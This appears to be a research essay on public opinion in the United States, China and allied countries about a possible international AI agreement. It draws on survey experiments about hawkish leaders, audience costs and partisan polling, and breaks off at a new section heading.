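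Scholars disagree about whether a real president can rely on this advantage. Before Donald Trump met North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, in 2018, Mattes and Weeks suggested that Trump's reputation would protect him at home, but the political scientists Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Ken Schultz were sceptical.

Leaders also have a reason to become known as hawks. *Issue Image Tradeoffs* (Friedman 2022) found that voters saw presidential candidates who seemed likely to raise defence spending as stronger leaders, even though most voters did not want higher spending. Voters were also more likely to back these candidates, after Friedman accounted for party, ideology and how closely the candidates' positions matched their own. A promise to win the AI race could likewise help a candidate among voters who would prefer safer AI, an effect that polls about policy alone would miss.

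### How the other country sees a hawk

A deal also needs a partner, and the qualities that reassure voters at home can worry people abroad. In 2021 the same two researchers ran two experiments on how Americans respond to an offer from another country. Respondents read a scenario set in 2027 in which Russia's leader, described as either a hawk or a dove, announced that he was closing military bases in the Arctic. They then chose whether the American president should build more bases there, keep the same number or close some.

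In one experiment, with 2,186 people, the United States had nine Arctic bases and Russia had seven, and Russia closed either one or five of its bases. In the other, with 2,389 people, the United States had seven bases and Russia had nine, and Russia closed either one or seven.

| Situation | Wanted to close American bases | Increase when the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|
| United States stronger, Russia closes one base | 37% | 16 points |
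| United States stronger, Russia closes five | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia stronger, Russia closes one | 18% | 3 points (could be chance) |
| Russia stronger, Russia closes seven | 44% | 6 points |

When Russia closed one base, Americans were 31 percentage points less likely to believe that a leader wanted peace if the leader was a hawk rather than a dove, whichever country was stronger. Larger offers won more support overall but did not significantly narrow the gap between hawks and doves.

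The balance of power also mattered. When Russia closed one of its nine bases, it still had eight to America's seven. Few Americans wanted to close any of their own in that case, and their view of the Russian leader made little difference. When Russia closed seven, it had only two left, and many more Americans were willing to respond.

The experiments suggest that a hawkish American president would find it easier to win support for an AI agreement at home but harder to win it in Beijing. If Chinese citizens think their country is behind in AI, they are in a similar position to the Americans facing a stronger Russia. A small American concession would then get little response, whoever offered it. A large one would get a stronger response, but would probably lose the president more support at home.

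This reasoning assumes that Chinese people would react to an American president much as Americans reacted to a Russian one, and nobody has tested that for AI. It also relies on the reactions of ordinary citizens, who don't negotiate agreements. However, respondents who resembled political elites in education, income and interest in politics reacted much like everyone else, so there is no obvious reason to expect officials to be more trusting.

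The terms of a deal could make a hawk's reputation matter less. In the experiments, one leader acts first and the other side has to guess why. An AI agreement could start on the same day in both countries, with inspections to show whether each was complying. Chinese officials would then have less need to believe that the president sincerely wanted to cooperate. For a hawk, inspections might address foreign suspicion better than a larger concession would, though these experiments didn't test inspections.

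### When a hawk breaks a promise

A president often earns a reputation as a hawk by making promises that are politically damaging to break. President Richards had a reputation for toughness, but he had not promised to keep troops in the Arctic. Trump has said a good deal about AI, including telling reporters in September 2026 that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). If he then agreed to a slowdown, his reputation might help him with voters, but the inconsistency might still hurt him.

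*Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that Republicans and Democrats penalized Trump equally for threatening another country and then backing down (an "audience cost"). The experiment, run between his election in 2016 and his inauguration, varied whether the leader was Trump, Barack Obama or just "The President". The result counts against some people's assumption that Trump's supporters would forgive him anything. Republicans could still have rated him much higher than Democrats did, whether or not he backed down.

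Evers and colleagues also found that Trump and Obama could reduce the loss by saying that backing down was in America's interest. Even Democrats accepted this from Trump, despite doubting his credibility. Trager and Vavreck had found no benefit from a similar excuse, but their survey was ten years older and did not name the president. Either difference could explain why the results differ. A president who signed an AI agreement after promising victory therefore could not safely rely on saying that it was in the national interest.

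The result may also be out of date. In 2016 Trump had no record in office, and Republicans have since had ten years to become attached to him or get used to his reversals. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that party loyalty will stop voters from punishing a broken promise.

### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Party cues should matter more for an AI agreement if AI becomes a partisan issue. AI is hardly partisan on some questions. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Although Trump favours deregulation, Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that only 13% of his 2024 voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI.

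But "at least somewhat risky" covers very different levels of worry. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. Very worried people are more likely to let AI affect their vote, so the gap between the parties' voters may be wider in an election than the milder question suggests.

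Events in September were also a natural test of Trump's influence. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, but Trump and his allies dismissed their calls as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He also said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

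Republicans didn't simply follow Trump in putting innovation first. In *Trump and AI*, a poll taken a few days later, they still put safety first by a wide margin, and only seven points less often than Democrats did. The same poll suggests one reason. Only 42% of Republicans thought that Trump put innovation first, while 28% thought he put safety first and 30% weren't sure. Many Republicans may have wanted safety and believed that Trump did too, in which case his actual stance wouldn't have changed their minds.

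Two polls on the pace of AI development seem to show Republicans moving toward Trump's view, but they aren't enough to establish a trend. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In late September, the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes found 76% and 54%. Only the Republican figure changed much. A difference in polling methods would often affect both parties' figures, but it can affect one party's more than the other's.

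Polls that repeat the same question give better evidence. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) tracks AI's net favourability, the share of people who view it favourably minus the share who view it unfavourably. Among Republicans, it fell from +17 in December 2025 to −1 in September 2026. It rose to +15 in early October, after Trump had hosted AI executives and argued that their companies should regulate themselves.

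That fits the idea that Republicans followed Trump, but it isn't the whole explanation. Net favourability also rose by 10 points among all Americans, from −9 to +1. If Republicans were 40% of the sample, their 16-point rise accounts for 6.4 of those points (0.4 × 16). Everyone else must then have risen by about 6 points (3.6 / 0.6), and few of them were taking cues from Trump. The alarming news of early September may have faded. Chance could also explain some of the Republican change. With 400 Republicans in each survey, a typical number, it could produce a change of up to about 13 points. And 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about Trump's event.

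Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. Since 2023, the Republican figure had fallen by nine points, while concern among Democrats had grown. The similarity between the parties may therefore be temporary.

Views of AI companies have also become more partisan. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to Axios (2026). But Anthropic's gap was only one point, even though it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Republicans automatically adopted the administration's dislikes, Anthropic's gap should have been much larger.

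### Who speaks for caution

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll from September, voters trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%, a gap within the margin of error (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Even so, AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. On AI, they led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30.

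Other polls disagree, partly because some make it easier to choose neither party.

| Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Chose neither side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothschild, on New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Labow, for AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Navigator Research, October | 32% | 23% | 44% |

Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from late September, also found a significant advantage for Democrats. Navigator Research found that far more people chose neither party or were unsure on AI than on immigration (20%) or on jobs and the economy (26%). A president could therefore still shape many voters' views of an AI agreement, but so could an opponent.

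AI executives who ask for limits on their own industry act against type, much like a hawk who makes peace. That might make them good messengers for voters who trust neither party, but few people know who they are. In the Navigator survey, 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with OpenAI's Sam Altman and 83% with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Those who knew them were more likely to dislike them than to like them.

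Elon Musk is far better known, and he joined the September call for a slowdown. His net favourability was −20 among all Americans but +31 among Republicans. He could therefore reach the voters a Democratic president would find hardest to persuade, although they would also hear Trump arguing the opposite.

### Have Republicans followed Trump on China?

Trump's diplomacy with Xi is another test of whether voters follow a leader. Americans' average rating of China rose between 2024 and 2026 in the Chicago Council's surveys, and Trump returned to office in between. But a national average doesn't show whether Republicans changed their minds. Even after Trump's meetings with Xi, his most loyal supporters, MAGA Republicans, were more likely than other Republicans in 2026 to want to limit China's power. They may have been even more hostile to China before, so he may still have influenced them.

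Diplomacy had not made Trump's China policy popular with voters in general either. In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 34% approved of it and 53% disapproved. The policy drew somewhat less opposition than his overall performance, which 34% approved of and 61% disapproved of.

### Following leaders or judging results

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether people judge a foreign policy by its results or by who supports it. Guisinger and Saunders describe both sides using research on war. John Mueller argued that public support falls with the logarithm of casualties, so support drops as much when deaths rise from 100 to 1,000 as when they rise from 1,000 to 10,000. But in Adam Berinsky's experiment on a hypothetical intervention in South Korea, party cues had a large effect and information about casualties had no significant effect.

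Both could be right about different situations. Berinsky ran his experiment in June 2006, when the Iraq war was going badly and had already divided the parties. Guisinger and Saunders would expect people to listen mainly to their own side in those conditions. In Mattes and Weeks's experiment, people used both kinds of evidence. They judged the president by how China responded, but they judged a hawk and a dove differently even when the result was the same.

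Voters would find it harder to judge the results of an AI agreement than those of a war. Death tolls are public, but voters can't easily tell whether shared testing has made AI safer. They would probably rely heavily on politicians at first, and judge for themselves only if something visible happened, such as China being caught cheating.

Trump would probably have an easier time winning Republican voters' support for an AI deal with China than a Democratic president would. Most of them already put safety ahead of innovation, even after he argued against slowing down, so he wouldn't need to persuade them that safety matters. He would have to persuade them to trust a deal with China, but his reputation as a hawk could help. A Democratic president would need to persuade the same voters while Republican leaders called the deal a surrender.

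## Public opinion in China

An AI agreement also needs China's signature, but China has no competitive national elections, so its citizens cannot vote President Xi out for cooperating. The only penalty he could face from the public is lost approval, which would restrain him only if it could lead to something the Communist Party fears.

### How the public can threaten an unelected government

Protest is the most visible danger. In September 2012, during a dispute with Japan over islands that both countries claim, protesters carried a giant national flag outside the Japanese embassy in Beijing. The police can't easily break up a crowd that says it is defending China, because the crowd may turn on the party. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that this makes protest useful in diplomacy, because a government that allows protests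 despite the risk and the difficulty of repressing them shows foreigners that conceding would hurt it at home.

Chinese people who are unhappy with foreign policy mostly complain online or to friends, if they complain at all. Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, asked about 2,000 people in May 2015 what they would do if dissatisfied with China's foreign policy. Forty percent said they would do nothing, and 15% had no complaints. Another 17% would complain on social media, 14% would talk to friends, 11% would complain to the government, and 2% mentioned protest. Two percent of Chinese adults is more than 20 million people, though far fewer would actually protest.

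Online complaints matter to the party partly because they can help people organize. Li and Chen cite 2013 research that found Chinese censors tolerated much criticism, even of leaders, but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

Rivals inside the party could also use an unpopular deal against the leader who signed it. Li and Chen cite an estimate from the early 1990s that fewer than 500 people, including Central Committee members, retired elders and top commanders, choose the party's leaders. Researchers can't survey that group, so Li and Chen looked at party members with university degrees as the closest substitute. Half of them would express their dissatisfaction in some way, compared with 40% of people who were neither members nor graduates. But ordinary members have no say in who leads the party. Xi has also concentrated power since 2015, so rivals may now find it harder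 to exploit public anger.

### Empty threats and broken promises

In 2014 Li and Chen repeated Tomz's experiment on empty threats with 3,261 Chinese adults, with China in place of the United States. The table shows how much more respondents disapproved when the government backed down than when it stayed out of the conflict from the start.

| What the government did before backing down | China | United States (Tomz) |
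|---|---|---|
| Threatened to use force | 12 points | 16 points |
| Moved its forces | 7.5 points | 16 points |
| Fought without losing soldiers | 6.8 points | 23 points |
| Fought and lost soldiers | 13 points | 32 points |

In China, public disapproval of backing down did not rise steadily as the government took stronger action beforehand, perhaps because people gave it some credit for using its military at all. Opinion moved mostly from neutral to disapproving. When the government backed down after a verbal threat, approval fell by only about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

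Vague threats may help a Chinese leader. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) ran two survey experiments on how Chinese citizens rate their government's handling of territorial and maritime disputes. One used an invented scenario, and the other reminded some respondents of selected recent events. People disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of "bluster," or vague threats that the government never carried out. In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, an American president lost about 15 points after a vague threat, so Beijing may have more freedom than Washington to talk tough about AI and then sign an agreement.

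That freedom probably shrinks if Beijing has first told people that they have been wronged. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* that leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. If Chinese leaders spent a year denouncing American chip controls as an insult to the nation, they would find it harder to accept limits on AI while those controls remained.

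Military threats are a poor model for an AI agreement, but Li and Chen also tested a commitment to cooperate. In their 2015 survey, 2,114 people read about a United Nations peacekeeping mission that eventually failed. In one version, China stayed out. In the others, it promised troops and sent them, promised troops and never sent them, or sent troops and withdrew them halfway through.

Breaking a promise raised disapproval by 7 points, and withdrawing raised it by 10. About 62% of those who explained why they disapproved of backing down mentioned China's reputation and credibility. A public commitment could therefore help sustain an AI agreement in China too.

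Even though the peacekeeping mission failed, approval of the government when it kept its promise to take part was within a percentage point of its level when China made no promise and stayed out. With about 530 people in each group, a penalty of around five points could have gone undetected. Peacekeeping also doesn't require China to trust a rival or give up a technology. Still, this is one of the few experiments to compare a government that cooperates with one that never promised anything, and it showed no sign that cooperation itself was unpopular.

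### Reasons people accept for backing down

Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested how Chinese leaders could make a concession easier for the public to accept. In their 2015 survey experiment, people read about an imagined conflict with Japan in which China's leaders backed down. Quek and Johnston varied the reasons the leaders gave or the circumstances in which they backed down, then compared approval across the versions.

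People approved of the concession more when the leaders threatened economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation, accepted UN mediation, or pointed out what war would cost China's economy. Approval did not rise when China backed down because of American military threats, which may even have made people more hostile.

Weiss and Dafoe found that two further messages raised approval. One linked restraint now to success later, and the other recalled China's past mistreatment by foreign powers. The second result is surprising, since such memories might be expected to make people want revenge. A leader who mentions them may be showing that restraint does not come from indifference or weakness.

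Some of these reasons would apply to AI better than others. China's leaders could present an agreement as the act of a peaceful and responsible power, and if the limits came from a UN process, they would not have to say they had accepted Washington's terms. The economic argument is weaker. A war would plainly damage China's development, but many people expect AI to speed it up, so opponents of a slowdown could also appeal to development. The economic argument would work better for a hotline or for rules against AI-made weapons, which would do the economy little harm.

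Chinese officials could defend an agreement that let China catch up by promising later success. But if they told their public that a pause would help China overtake the United States, the agreement's opponents in Washington would quote them to American voters.

These results make Salib's advice that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development look riskier. Beijing might give in for strategic reasons and then be unable to explain the concession to its public. The threat would probably do less harm if American officials made it in private. The public reaction might also be milder than the one Quek and Johnston found, because they tested a military threat and throttling is an economic one.

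### A rival to deal with

Most people in China distrust the United States but still want to cooperate with it. In a survey conducted from 25 April to 16 June 2025, 17% considered the United States a friend of China and 83% did not (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*). A majority wanted Beijing both to cooperate with the United States and to contain American power. Only 15% wanted mainly to limit that power, according to *New Chinese Public Opinion Survey*, China Focus' report on the same poll.

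China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity* reports similarly mixed views in a later survey of 2,506 adults, conducted from October 2025 to January 2026. Of those surveyed, 73% regarded the United States as a national security threat, but people also saw shared interests in areas including technological innovation. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) reports the survey's conclusion that the public was "ready to deal but not back down."

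China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports that people in China were willing to make sacrifices in another trade war and expected the United States to treat China as an equal. If they expect the same on AI, a freeze that preserved America's lead would be hard to defend in China. A common ceiling would not preserve that lead, so it would be easier to defend in China and harder to defend in the United States.

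The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing asked more directly about AI for its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). In July and September 2025, 2,000 people rated threats to China from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

| Threat to China | Average score |
|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 3.60 |
| Other countries cutting China off from technology | 3.28 |
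| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 |
| Uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI | 2.86 |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 |

About three in ten respondents rated uncontrolled AI a high threat, and nearly four in ten rated it a low one. It worried people more than nuclear war did, but less than being cut off from foreign technology. An agreement that relaxed American chip controls in exchange for safety limits would therefore address something more Chinese people fear than uncontrolled AI. But Schumer accused Trump of using chip sales to hand China the race, so the concession that would most increase support for an agreement in China could be the most politically damaging one for an American president.

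Suspicion of American motives would make any offer harder to accept. In the CISS survey, 79% thought the United States was trying to contain China's development, while 15% thought it hoped to cooperate for common prosperity. Many Chinese people might therefore see an American proposal to slow AI as another attempt to contain China. Parallel experiments in China and the United States, described on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, found that people in both countries reasoned in ways that fit the security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to protect itself look threatening to the other. Encouraging people to consider the other side's perspective could backfire when they felt their country's identity or goals were under threat.

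### Liking AI and wanting limits on it

More than 85% of Chinese people see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. This optimism does not necessarily mean that the Chinese public would oppose slowing AI down. People may expect AI to do good because they expect the government to control it.

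The clearest evidence comes from *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024), which surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, in April 2024. Of these students, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. Yet 61% thought that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, while 26% thought it would be safe however much they cooperated. At least 41% of the students (80 + 61 − 100) must therefore have believed both that AI would do more good than harm and that its safe development required cooperation.

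The students were less keen on pausing AI development, with 35% supporting a six-month pause on the most advanced systems and 43% opposing one. An earlier Chinese poll by the Center for Long-Term AI, which Corvino and Li cite, found that 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model in early 2023), and another 6% supported a pause on all research into large models. But 91% wanted mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in social services.

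The question about rules didn't mention any drawback, so the 91% is probably inflated, but wording alone can't explain a gap of almost 60 points. People in China, like Americans, seem much more willing to support safety rules than a halt. An agreement on common testing would probably be more popular in both countries than a pause.

Enthusiasm for AI may also come partly from fear. In Asterisk, Zilan Qian argues that for people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism can be hard to tell apart from a fear of being left behind. A worker who learns to use AI because everyone else is doing so might welcome a slowdown that applied to everyone but reject one that seemed to leave China behind. General questions about optimism can't show which reaction is more common.

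In the seven-country experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation of AI to international regulation, whereas Americans had no clear preference. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Chinese respondents agreed fairly strongly that machines must never decide over life and death without human control (an average of 5.5 out of 7), but they also leaned towards accepting defence systems that destroy enemy units without human intervention (5.0). Trump and Xi's vague commitment to keep humans involved in military decisions is compatible with both views, but a stricter commitment might not be.

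None of these surveys asked people to judge a government that had signed an AI agreement with the United States. The survey of students came closest, but someone can believe that cooperation is necessary for safety and still think Beijing gave away too much to get it.

### How far to trust the answers

Chinese respondents may hide opinions that could get them into trouble. In a poll, self-censorship pushes answers towards the official position, so if Beijing favours talks on AI, support for them will look higher than it is. An experiment compares two groups, and because both censor themselves, much of the error cancels out.

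Comparing survey groups doesn't completely cancel the effect of self-censorship. Suppose 40% of people really disapprove when the government stays out of a conflict and 52% disapprove after an empty threat, a difference of 12 points. If a quarter of those who disapprove in each group hide it, the survey will record 30% and 39%, a difference of only 9 points, and audience costs will look smaller than they are. Weiss and Dafoe examined in an appendix whether self-censorship had weakened their results. In Li and Chen's 2014 surveys, 41% of respondents disapproved of what the government did and 33% approved, so many people were evidently willing to criticize an imaginary decision, though they might be more careful about a real one that Xi had signed.

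A list experiment partly protects respondents by asking how many statements they agree with, not which ones. Researchers give one group four harmless statements and a second group the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "the government should not accept limits on AI to please the United States." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive one.

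This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, chance could move that 30% by about 9 points either way, compared with about 2 points if all 2,000 people answered a direct question. The method also doesn't protect anyone who agrees with all five statements, since their total reveals every answer, and it can't reassure people who think that any answer is dangerous.

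Who takes a survey may affect its results as much as whether they hide their views. Li and Chen recruited from an online panel whose members were younger, more urban and better educated than the population. About 90% of the people in their 2014 surveys had a university or college degree. Backing down raised disapproval by 10 points among graduates but by only 3.8 points among everyone else. If one adult in five had a degree, the average for the country would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3.8, or about 5 points, half the graduates' figure. This estimate is rough because so few people without degrees took part.

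The same bias could exaggerate enthusiasm for AI. *中国公民对人工智能的认知及态度分析* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Chinese citizens understand and view AI, cites earlier research which found that highly educated people were more supportive of AI, while older people and workers in traditional industries were more likely to feel anxious and resist it. CISS's quotas for age, sex, region and urban or rural residence help, but rural people who join online surveys may still differ from those who don't.

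Researchers in China also can't ask everything they would like to. In their experiments, they ask how well "the Chinese government" handled a crisis, whereas researchers in the United States ask about the president. Even an honest answer would not show whether a deal had damaged Xi personally or helped a rival.

### Does Beijing follow public opinion or make it?

Chinese officials often say that nationalism at home limits how far they can compromise. *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* points out that the party nonetheless has extensive means of controlling public opinion. If the party creates the nationalist anger, it could presumably calm it too, and foreign negotiators should not accept that anger as an excuse.

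There is good evidence that official decisions and news coverage change public opinion. The survey by Kafura and colleagues was under way when China and the United States announced a trade agreement on 12 May 2025. According to China Focus, people interviewed afterwards had better opinions of the United States and were more supportive of cooperation. They might have just liked the terms, and the people interviewed before and after may have differed in other ways. But the announcement clearly did not provoke widespread hostility towards a deal with a rival.

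Tsinghua CISS directly tested how news affects opinion. Some respondents read positive, neutral or negative reports about trade between China and the United States, while a control group read nothing. The control group then rated the United States 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 48 after positive news, 50 after neutral news and 35 after negative news. Changing the tone from negative to positive could therefore raise ratings by about 13 points. Neutral news may have scored slightly higher than positive news by chance, or because people discounted reports that seemed too favourable.

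State media have already presented the case for caution on AI. In an interview in People's Daily (2026), the party's main newspaper, the AI researcher Zeng Yi argued that it was better to slow down a little and secure the foundations of safety than to rush, and that making superintelligence safe for everyone required global cooperation. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts in English under the heading "Better slow than sorry." *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects similar warnings from Xi and other officials. MIRI campaigns against building superintelligence and had a reason to look for such statements, but they do show that a Chinese leader who signed an agreement could justify it with arguments already made in public. In *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing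 AI safety organization Concordia AI, Wagner and Lindblad (2026) described Chinese experts as cautiously optimistic when the AI dialogue with the United States began in May.

There is also strong evidence that public opinion does constrain China's leaders. Weiss called Chinese attitudes in five surveys taken between 1998 and 2016 "generally hawkish," according to the Washington Free Beacon's *China's Growing Hawkishness*. Majorities supported higher military spending and sending troops to recover disputed islands. Explicit threats also lowered approval of the government in experiments by Li and Chen and by Weiss and Dafoe, which would not have happened if the party could change opinion at will.

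But hawkish publics can still accept compromise. *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (The Diplomat, 2014) reports a survey on the maritime disputes in which more than 57% supported a negotiated compromise and more than 61% supported UN arbitration. In the same survey, 41% accepted sending troops over the islands that Japan also claims. This share is lower than the majorities Weiss described, which suggests that question wording matters in China too.

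The two views are compatible if timing matters. Beijing has the most control over public opinion before it takes a public position. Once it has denounced an insult or made an explicit threat, people can judge a later retreat against what it said. On AI, it has spoken more often of safety and cooperation than of humiliation, and few people seem to consider AI the centre of the rivalry. In the CISS survey, only 8% called technological competition the most important factor in relations with the United States, while 52% chose economic and trade interests. Xi could therefore probably sign an agreement on equal terms without much trouble at home, but one that looked like surrender to American pressure would be riskier.

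Beijing also has a reason to exaggerate the danger of a public backlash, since a government that seems unable to concede may get better terms. Chubb (2026) argues in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* that a wave of online nationalism helped China deter the Philippines from resisting its 2012 seizure of Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea.

If Chinese negotiators cited public anger to win better terms on AI, the Americans might believe them and become less willing to make a deal. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* found in a survey of 799 foreign experts that Americans were at first the most confident that China would back down in an imagined crisis. After they learned of Chinese public opinion, experts from the United States, Britain and Australia were more likely than those from six other countries in the region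 to conclude that China was resolute. But Chinese publicity was more likely to make experts favour a tough response than caution or compromise.

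## Surveys asked in several countries, including US allies

An AI agreement between the United States and China would work better if American allies joined it, since some of them develop AI or make equipment that chip factories need. Their leaders also have to consider voters. Polls by different pollsters are hard to compare across countries, so the best evidence comes from surveys that ask the same questions in several countries.

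### International rules or national ones

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports a conjoint experiment that the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, came from governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

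The table shows how many percentage points two of these features added to the chance that people chose a proposal.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3 (could be chance) | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0 (could be chance) | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 3.4 |
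| United States | 16.8 | 0.4 (could be chance) |

Across all seven countries, international rules added 2.9 points. That slightly understates the preference, because three in seven pairs had two national proposals or two international ones. When people chose between a national and an international proposal, they picked the international one about 53% of the time (50 + 2.9 × 7/8). For warfare, the figure was 54%.

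The American sample was large enough to give a margin of error of about 1.3 points. Because the estimated effect is close to zero, making a rule international probably changes Americans' support for it by less than 2 points either way. A president would therefore neither gain nor lose much support for a policy just by agreeing on it with other countries, as long as the countries weren't named.

Germans liked international rules more than Americans did, and the 3.8-point difference is about twice its margin of error. The British also seemed to like them more than Americans did, but that 3-point difference could be due to chance.

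The purpose of the rules affected support much more than whether they were national or international. In Germany, safety added five times as many points as international scope did. The kind of proposal that most resembles an AI agreement is international, written by governments and aimed at safety. Based on the published estimates, people would choose it over a typical alternative about 65% of the time in Germany and the United Kingdom, 60% in the United States and 54% in China. In China, a national version would do better, at 58%.

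Lundgren and Tallberg first asked people whether their country should work with others on global problems even if it lost some sovereignty. Those who agreed preferred international rules, while those who disagreed had, on average, almost no preference for or against them. Americans' answers to this question were more evenly spread than those of Brazilians or Indians, which may partly explain why Americans had no overall preference.

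Around four in ten respondents failed a demanding attention check. Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences, so careless answers probably made the differences look smaller than they really are.

### How many countries, and who writes the rules

The proposals in that experiment were too simple to resemble a treaty. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, tested more detailed ones on 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Their proposals varied in four ways:

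- 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries took part.
- The United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together led the drafting.
- Enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent.
- The agreement covered AI risks in general or one problem, such as autonomous weapons, job losses or the use of personal data.

People most strongly preferred that more countries take part. They also preferred that the UN lead the drafting, and they strongly supported some forms of enforcement. Gallego and colleagues varied enforcement at random, so their result shows that enforcement itself can add support. The Maryland survey on autonomous weapons left that question open.

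They varied how many countries took part in the agreement but not which ones. An agreement among 40 countries could consist entirely of American allies and friends, but one among 160 would look odd without China. The preference for wide membership may therefore mean that people would accept or even want China as a member. But respondents may have thought that more countries would make the rules work better, without having any particular member in mind.

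China did appear by name as a possible author of the rules, which is different from being bound by them. Someone who would strongly object to living under Chinese rules might welcome China accepting limits written by the UN. UN drafting could also help in China, where Quek and Johnston found that people accepted a concession more readily when the UN had mediated.

None of these proposals included a cost. In a related study of the same six countries, *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it and the alternatives to government rules. In most policy areas, arguments about costs lowered support for regulation the most. Opponents of an agreement in Germany or Japan might therefore lower public support more by talking about lost growth than by talking about sovereignty.

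### Which country people think is ahead

Opponents can accuse an American president of giving away a lead over China, but British and French leaders have no such lead to give away, and many of their voters think the United States doesn't have one either. The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that people in 11 of those countries, including France, Canada and the United Kingdom, saw China as the leader. Just over half of Americans, and majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam, saw the United States as the dominant AI power. In Germany, only 23% did.

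It is unclear how many people believe China leads in AI. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports "a clear majority" in each of the 11 countries. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* puts the share at 40% or more in Canada, Britain and France, which suggests that China was sometimes only the most common answer rather than the majority view.

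The American result is hard to reconcile with a Pew Research Center survey (2026), in which Americans who picked one country as more advanced in AI chose China by three to one. Perhaps being asked about a "dominant" power made people think of the size of American companies. Neither figure reliably measures how many Americans believe their country has an AI lead to lose.

Voters' belief that China is ahead could help or hurt allied leaders who support a shared limit on AI development. Voters might like a limit because it would restrain the country they think is winning. But a freeze at current levels would leave their own country behind both superpowers, and an opponent could call it a deal between Washington and Beijing to keep everyone else out. Some voters may be receptive to that argument, since more than three-quarters of people in the Public First poll wanted to keep their data inside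 their own country.

AI may also matter more to these voters than the rivalry does. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third of people in the 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of geopolitical rivalries. But many may have been thinking of jobs or misinformation, which an agreement with China might not address.

### Whom people abroad trust

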